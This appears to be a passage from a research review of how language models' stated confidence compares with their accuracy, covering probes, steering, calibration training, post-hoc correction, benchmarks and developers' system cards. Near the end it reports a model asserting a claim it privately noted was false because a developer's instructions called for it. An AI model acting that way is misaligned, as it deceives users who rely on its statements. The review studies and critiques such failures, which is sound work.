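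*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap on forecasting questions. ECE was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated confidence, and forecasts the model stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar asked why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy when its activations predict that accuracy fairly well. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU and the competition problems in MATH. Each model answered every question 50 times. The researchers trained one linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

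In the base version of Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. Each linear probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations along which its prediction rises. The cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

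Nearly perpendicular probe directions are limited evidence of separation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular directions can still make correlated predictions. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stricter test, in which they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. So most of the information that predicts stated confidence is separate from the information that predicts accuracy.

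They also compared two prompts, this time finding each direction by subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values. With a prompt for a confidence rating alone, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached 0.26. With a prompt for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations associated with high stated confidence tended to be associated with low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem registers as confidence. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning, and in their printed prompt the rating comes before the solution. The instruction to do both tasks may therefore explain the negative cosine.

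Their method for improving calibration has two stages:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The researchers adjust this estimate with a nondecreasing function fitted on separate questions.
2. They measure how average stated confidence changes with the strength of a steering vector. For each new question, they choose the strength that should make the model state the probe's estimate.

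The results on MATH were:

| | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Before ÷ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although its figures range from 3.4 to 10.6 times. The second stage only makes the model write the number the probe already produced, so it adds no information about correctness. A developer with access to the activations could show users that number directly.

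Steering vectors from the base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama, they moved average stated confidence from 88% to as low as 11% or as high as 96%. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that post-training leaves the underlying signal intact but that stated confidence doesn't reflect it. However, the vectors that transferred control stated confidence. Miao and Ungar didn't test whether the base model's accuracy probe still worked after post-training, which would test their claim more directly.

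### Components that raise stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model forms its confidence just after it finishes an answer, stores it at that position and retrieves it when asked. Steering the activations there changed the confidence the model stated, while steering at control positions did not.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make a model's stated confidence too high. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, MMLU and Natural Questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They kept the cases where this preference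 dropped sharply and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop.

Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, they were mainly MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token position separately) in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were four MLP blocks and two attention heads in the second half of the network. The top components were largely the same on all three datasets. On PopQA and Natural Questions, cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

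The researchers then intervened on the top ten components at the last token before the rating. Ablation replaced each component's output with its average from the prompts containing the substituted answers. Steering subtracted α times the average difference between the original and substituted prompts. Neither changed the answers themselves. These are the results on PopQA:

| | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier score | Llama ECE | Llama Brier score |
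| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Calibration was usually best at moderate steering strength. Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations. The components may belong to a larger system for estimating confidence, which strong steering disrupts. Alternatively, because the steering direction is an average over many questions, it may fit each one only roughly, and a larger α would magnify the error.

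More simply, strong steering apparently pushed Qwen's confidence to nearly zero on every question. A model that always states 0% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score that both equal its accuracy. Qwen got about 17% of the PopQA questions right, and at α = 0.8 both scores were 0.170. On Natural Questions, it got 20.3% right, and the same strength gave an ECE of 0.201 and a Brier score of 0.204. The best strength therefore seems to be just the one at which the model's falling confidence matches its accuracy.

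Steering also did little to make confidence informative. Qwen's best Brier score on PopQA was 0.130, only slightly better than the 0.141 it would have scored by stating 17% for every answer. When α rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in Llama, ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score got worse. Since the answers were the same, resolution, which ECE does not measure, almost certainly fell.

Another test suggests that these components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, not whether it is true. In Qwen, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 points when the researchers substituted the correct answer, 7.7 for a different plausible but wrong answer, and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. This fits the "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, in which models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

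But the researchers selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. When they analyzed the cases where it raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. Qwen may therefore have another pathway that does respond to correctness.

### Lowering confidence only on wrong answers

Lowering confidence on every answer also lowers it on answers that deserve high confidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tried to avoid this by intervening only when a probe indicates that an answer is probably wrong. They had Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B solve math problems and then write "yes" or "no" when asked if they were confident. Qwen wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

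Between the answer and the "yes" or "no" comes a short stretch of fixed text. While the model processes it, the probe reads a middle layer and estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong. The method then rescales attention heads in the next four layers:

new head output = (1 + (g − 1)s) × old head output

Here s is the probe's estimate, or zero if the estimate is below 0.5, and g is a number learned separately for each head. If g is 0.2 and s is 0.9, the head's output shrinks to 28% of its original size. If s is zero, the output stays the same. The researchers trained g on 5,000 problems to change "yes" to "no" after wrong answers and keep "yes" after right ones, then tested it on another 5,000.

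| | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, no intervention | 0.219 | 0.665 | | |
| At the last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| At five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no intervention | 0.263 | 0.768 | | |
| At the last token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| At five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

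The percentages cover only answers that originally came with a "yes". If 75 of 100 such answers were right, the last-token version for Qwen would change the "yes" to "no" for about 21 of the 25 wrong answers and 8 of the 75 right ones.

The large rise in Qwen's AUROC is the most important result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and lowering them all together would not change that order. Information about correctness was evidently present in the middle of the network but mostly missing from the final "yes" or "no". However, the probe had been trained on correctness labels to find that information. Li and colleagues don't compare their method with reporting the probe's estimate directly, which might work as well. They also tested the method only on math problems from the collection that supplied the training data, so its performance on other subjects is unclear.

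### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to state better-calibrated confidence on its own, using the same Brier-based reward as Wu and colleagues. They report that ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

The first ECE figure can't be right if it covers the same answers as the rest of the table. Before training, average confidence was 86.9% and accuracy was 34.5%, so ECE must be at least 0.52, the difference between them. Two other tables report identical accuracies and seem to describe the same 500 questions, but ECE falls from 0.357 to 0.036 in one and from 0.647 to 0.133 in the other. All the tables show a large improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

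Other measurements suggest the stated confidence also became more informative. Its correlation with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same question rose from 0.18 to 0.52. On HotpotQA, average confidence after training was 53% for right answers and 29% for wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the training overcorrected and left the model underconfident. Accuracy was 68%, but average confidence works out to about 48%.

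Guo and colleagues compared the model's activations at the confidence number before and after this training to see how deeply it had changed the model. They used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. It was close to 1 in every layer, and they conclude that training sharpened a signal that already existed. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a measure of overall geometry can miss a change along a single direction.

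Guo and colleagues trained a different model to write a marker whenever its reasoning became uncertain. In this model, the activations at the marker diverged more and more from the original model's toward the last layers, even though the two kinds of training had changed the weights by similar amounts. After training, the marker caught many more errors but also raised many more false alarms. Based on their averages over six datasets, its frequency rose from about 46% to 82% of wrong answers and from 3% to 36% of right ones.

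A developer can also use a probe to train the confidence a model states, so that the model can later answer without the probe. Xi and colleagues took answers sampled from Qwen3-14B, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited answers. The fine-tuned model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for the original reasoning model. On the other datasets, its average ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original.

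### What correction after the fact can do

Developers can also correct the model's confidence values without changing the model. The simplest way is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used to largely repair the calibration of models trained with RLHF. For a single confidence value, it divides the log odds by a fitted number. This keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and can't raise resolution, but it can reduce the reliability term.

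Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, so it worked poorly when Zhao and colleagues applied it to stated confidence on questions that the models usually got wrong. For Qwen on Natural Questions, it lowered ECE from 0.555 only to 0.304, about the gap between 50% and the model's 20% accuracy. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log odds, lowered ECE to 0.016, which was better than the 0.103 that Zhao and colleagues got by steering the model's components.

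Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, used a more flexible function. They trained a small neural network that takes one confidence score and returns the chance that the answer is right. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, with the probability of the whole answer as the score:

| | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
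| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.637 → 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.736 |
| SciQ | 0.560 → 0.039 | 0.701 → 0.700 |
| PopQA | 0.802 → 0.061 | 0.330 → 0.691 |

On TriviaQA and SciQ, the correction removed most of the miscalibration but barely changed the ranking. On PopQA, AUROC more than doubled, but the information behind that gain was already in the original scores. Their AUROC of 0.330 means that wrong answers usually had higher scores than right ones, so reversing the order would by itself raise AUROC to 0.670. The network can do this because its output doesn't have to rise with the score. It can also treat middling scores differently from high and low ones, which may account for the rest of the gain.

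A reversed correction would do harm on a dataset like TriviaQA, where higher scores already go with right answers. Developers therefore need to test corrections on the kind of questions they will use them for. When Srey and colleagues fitted corrections for Ministral 3 8B on SciQ and applied them to PopQA, average ECE over ten kinds of scores still improved, but AUROC fell by 0.06.

They also prove a limit on how well any score can rank answers:

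|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

Here p is the share of right answers and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If half the answers are right and I is 0.01 (in natural-log units), AUROC must lie between about 0.36 and 0.64. The same limit applies after any correction to the score, because no function of a score can contain more information about correctness than the score does. To do better, developers have to add information, for example by combining two scores or by reading the activations, as probes and CORAL do.

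### Whether the model uses the information

A probe that predicts correctness shows that the activations contain information about it, but not that the model uses this information to judge its answers. The probe learned from thousands of labeled answers which patterns accompany errors, and the model may never have learned that connection. For example, an unfamiliar name in a question can be detected in the activations and makes an error more likely. Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the question's words often did as well as their probes. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it predicts accuracy from the question alone. Their claim that a model "knows" when it is likely wrong is stronger than this evidence supports.

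*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect that a model was reasoning from corrupted input, but it stresses that detecting such a state doesn't guarantee that one can predict what the model will do. In its experiments, stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible.

Interventions provide better evidence of what a model uses. When Zhao and colleagues changed a few components, stated confidence changed too, so those components help produce it. But Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction and didn't intervene on the accuracy direction, which they only read. Steering along the accuracy direction would show whether it affects anything the model writes. If neither the answers nor the stated confidence changed, the model would probably contain information that it doesn't use.

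Most of these studies also started with finished models, so they can't show what truthfulness training preserved. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training, and steering with the base model's direction also worked on the post-trained model. They also examined "entropy neurons", which make token probabilities more or less spread out with little direct effect on which token is favored. The base and post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain the change in confidence.

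This suggests that post-training leaves at least some of the model's representation of truth intact. However, Du and colleagues gave the model simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. A direction that separates obvious truths from obvious falsehoods could survive even if the model lost its finer-grained uncertainty about its own answers.

A direct test would be to train a correctness probe on a model before a truthfulness intervention, then apply that probe and a newly trained one to the same questions afterward. If the old probe still worked while the model's stated confidence became less calibrated, the damage would be in how the model reports its uncertainty. If only the new probe worked, the information would have survived in a different form. If both failed, the intervention would probably have destroyed the information, or at least made it unreadable to such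 probes. None of these studies ran this test on a model trained or edited to be more truthful. Guo and colleagues came closest by examining one model before and after training, but their reward was designed to improve calibration as well as accuracy.

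## Measurements of deployed models

Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of the models people use most, or compare those models with their base versions. But they can prompt a model to state its confidence, or record whether it declines to answer. Evidence about deployed models therefore mostly concerns stated confidence and abstention.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, which Scale AI, a data company, built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the answer and checks it against the key. Scale AI then groups the answers by confidence and computes

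calibration error = √(sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × (accuracy − average confidence)²)

This is the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score. It equals the expected calibration error (ECE) if the gap has the same size in every group, and is larger otherwise.

When Scale AI first published results, the models had calibration errors above 80% and got fewer than 10% of the questions right. By August 2025, the leaderboard listed 33 models, 28 of which had calibration errors of 70% or more. The most accurate model got 25% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 50%. Models with similar accuracy differed widely in calibration. Five models got between 18% and 22% right, and their calibration errors ranged from 34% to 72%.

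Leading models have since become much more accurate on these questions, which would lower the errors even if the models' stated confidence had not changed.

Some of the overconfidence also comes from how Scale AI chose the questions. It considered a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated on them. On a test made up of only the 200 questions it got wrong, the same model would have 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 80%. The effect is weaker for models that were not used in the filtering, but different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

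*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked into why two new reasoning models had much lower errors than earlier ones. It also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which was easy for all of them.

| | Accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam | Average confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy, GSM8K | Average confidence | Calibration error |
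| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |

The gap between average confidence and accuracy on the hard questions was 85 points for o1 and 35 for o3. Higher accuracy accounts for 12 points of the drop and lower confidence for the other 38. In many of the training experiments, by contrast, calibration improved only because accuracy rose.

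o3's confidence contained little information about which answers were right. On the hard questions, its accuracy showed no clear relationship to its confidence. Han and colleagues also replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. This gave o3 an error of 36%, hardly worse than the 34% from its own confidence. For o1, the random numbers gave a much lower error than its own confidence (45% against 83%), but only because their average of 50% was closer to o1's accuracy. An AUROC would have been a better test of whether the confidence was informative.

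The published errors also seem slightly too low. The formula can't give an error smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but o1's gap was 85 points and its published error was 83. The published errors for random confidence are 4 to 6 points lower than the formula gives. Leaving the most confident few percent of answers out of the calculation would produce both discrepancies. The problem affects all four models, so it probably doesn't change their order.

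On GSM8K, o3 had the worst calibration of the four models because it was underconfident. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, with no change in accuracy. It gave no explanation, so the change in wording alone seems to have reduced the error. However, o3 adjusted its confidence to difficulty more than o1 did, averaging 29 points lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones, compared with 7 points for o1.

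### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

A model can evidently look overconfident or underconfident depending on the test. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied this in eleven models, including o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses before collecting the data, so they had less room to pick favorable results.

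Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average of 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test and when judging whether given answers contained made-up facts. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which they found easy, all except the smallest model were underconfident. The overall 9-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an easier mix could have made the same models look underconfident on average.

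Ordinary question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, which works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and asks for the age at death.
2. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
3. The researchers work out the actual probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration.

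Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80. Guessing within one year is hard for anybody. Because the life tables give the exact probability, the comparison avoids the noise that comes from marking each answer simply right or wrong. (Michael and colleagues had originally planned to mark the answers that way, and they list this as a change to their plan.)

For guesses within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, while confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

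The average hides a large difference between the five models sold as reasoning models and the six chat models. The last column of the table shows how many points overconfidence rises for each one-point drop in the chance that the best possible guess is right. A value of 0 means confidence fully follows difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't respond to difficulty at all.

| | Chance of being right | Average confidence | ECE | Hard-easy effect |
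| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The reasoning models and chat models guessed almost equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their calibration. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Chat models also rounded more: 91% of their stated confidences were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

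Developers usually train reasoning models heavily with rewards for correct answers. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, such training left stated confidence uninformative, but the LifeEval results show that it doesn't always have that effect in a finished product. However, the reasoning models were also mostly newer and larger than the chat models, and LifeEval suits them unusually well. A model can judge the difficulty from the question and calculate the probability if it remembers roughly how ages at death are distributed, whereas a model that has misremembered an obscure fact has nothing comparable to calculate from. The life tables may also have been in the training data. The reasoning model o3 was almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval but 35 points overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam and 13 points underconfident on GSM8K.

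The hard-easy effect complicates any comparison of a model before and after truthfulness training. Training that raises accuracy makes the same test easier for the model. If the model's confidence rises less than its accuracy does, overconfidence will shrink on hard questions and underconfidence may grow on easy ones, even if the training did not change how the model estimates its confidence.

### Stated confidence in small models

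Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found an extreme case of confidence that doesn't vary with accuracy. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets.

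These are the results for Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 22.4% | 0.631 | 86% | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 42.9% | 0.412 | 84% | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 59.0% | 0.389 | 98% | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 69.2% | 0.211 | 90% | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 78.5% | 0.129 | 91% | 0.629 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Average confidence shows no steady trend with model size, although accuracy more than triples. Calibration therefore improved because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was high at every size, not because average confidence fell. A developer who saw only the ECE column might conclude that larger models are much better at judging when they are likely to be wrong.

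The largest Qwen models became somewhat better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (see the AUROC column), but this didn't happen in every family. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the ARC questions right with an ECE of only 0.068, yet its AUROC was 0.51, about chance level.

Shen also checked whether a developer could use stated confidence to decide which answers to pass to a human. The method uses 200 labeled questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate is under a set limit, with at least 95% assurance. With a limit of 20%, it found a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and with a limit of 10% it found none. The small sample partly explains the failures at 10%. Qwen2.5 14B got only 8% of its accepted ARC answers wrong with the 20% limit, but 200 questions were too few to give 95% assurance of a rate below 10%.

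Applying Platt scaling to the confidences afterward cut ECE to as low as 0.015 but couldn't help with this task, because it left the answers in the same order of confidence.

Shen also found that the right option came first in all 817 questions in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen's software used. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Shuffling is necessary in any evaluation that scores the chosen letter, but not in one that compares the probabilities of the written answers.

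### How often models guess instead of abstaining

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a measure of guessing for new releases. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on 41 topics without access to the web, and each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. From these counts it calculates

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + abstentions)

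In other words, the rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of abstaining, out of those it didn't answer correctly. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Effort is the setting for how long the model reasons.

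| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

"High" is the top setting for Google's models, so a lower reasoning setting doesn't explain the difference. Google seems to have made its models decline to answer much more often, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's improvement over earlier Gemini models to fewer hallucinations. A model can guess often and still have broad knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the test's questions correctly.

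A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Two invented models with 100 questions each show the difference:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Knows less, seldom guesses | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 9% |

A user would have slightly more reason to trust an answer from the first model. However, the hallucination rate can get worse as a model becomes more truthful. If the first model learned the four answers it had declined to give, its rate would rise from 60% to 100% without it making any new errors.

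The hallucination rate also isn't a calibration error, because the test doesn't use confidence figures. A model trained with a calibration reward such as RLCR could answer every question and state an accurate, low confidence on its guesses. Its hallucination rate would be 100% and its ECE zero. Another model might decline 40 questions out of 100 and answer the other 60 with 100% confidence, getting 54 right. Its hallucination rate would be 13%, but its confidence would be 10 points too high.

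The best rate isn't zero either. Even a model that answers only when its chance of being right justifies answering will sometimes be wrong, and every error raises the rate. The measure does show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which calibration on given answers leaves out. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so developers have had little reason to discourage guessing.

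### What developers report about honesty

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty and fewer hallucinations among the main aims of that model's training. Its description of honesty includes asserting only what the model believes, avoiding false impressions, and calibration, which it describes as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Not guessing when unsure is a rule about when to answer, and a model can follow it without being calibrated on the answers it gives, as the theory of abstention showed.

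Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, compares that model with Claude Mythos 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. The newer model abstained less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57. The difference from Mythos 5's slightly higher score was within the margin of error, and both models scored higher than any other Claude model.

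A nearly unchanged net score suggests that about half of the additional answers were right, if the two models had the same knowledge. For example, if the older model declined ten questions and the newer one answered five of them right and five wrong, accuracy would rise and the net score would stay the same. The newer model would be worse for users who lose more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, unless it labeled its guesses as guesses. The card doesn't report whether it did, and none of the four tests in the card's section on honesty and hallucinations compares stated confidence with accuracy.

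Results on other measures of honesty were mixed. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 made up the contents of files and messages and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. But it did worse on the MASK benchmark than any Claude model since Mythos Preview, because it was more willing to assert false claims when a developer's instructions called for them. For instance, it would write that the moon landing was faked after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but seemed harmless. This failure of honesty isn't evidence about calibration.

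The card for the next model, Claude Fable 5.2, uses "calibrated" more loosely. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to plan research. The card calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This judgment may matter more to a researcher than a score on trivia questions, but it can't be compared with an ECE because it isn't based on checking probabilities against outcomes.

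OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one hallucination test, which measures performance on cases that users had flagged. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the GPT-6.1 Terra model, lists the same test. The flagged cases come from real use, which is an advantage over trivia. But if users flagged them because an earlier model got them wrong, the test has the same problem as Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the earlier errors were probably bad luck, so a new model with the same abilities would make fewer errors on those cases. The test also measures truthfulness rather than calibration.

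Full calibration figures for two successive models still wouldn't isolate the effect of honesty training. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 may differ in their training text, their reasoning training and many other respects, any of which could change how often a model guesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was more useful because it compared one model before and after post-training, although that post-training also combined several kinds of training.

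Researchers outside the companies can't easily supply the missing measurements. Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but couldn't get usable probabilities from o3 or the DeepSeek models. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, they found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability, and often slightly better. This result is hard to interpret because the models reasoned before answering, which inflates token probabilities. Measuring agreement among repeated answers doesn't require token probabilities, but Han and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 times as much computation as a normal evaluation on hard reasoning questions.

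Developers could run a much better test by asking the same questions of versions of a model saved just before and just after honesty training, and recording their answers, abstentions and stated confidence. This would separate the effect of that training from everything else that changes between releases. Anthropic already saves versions of its models at various points in training.
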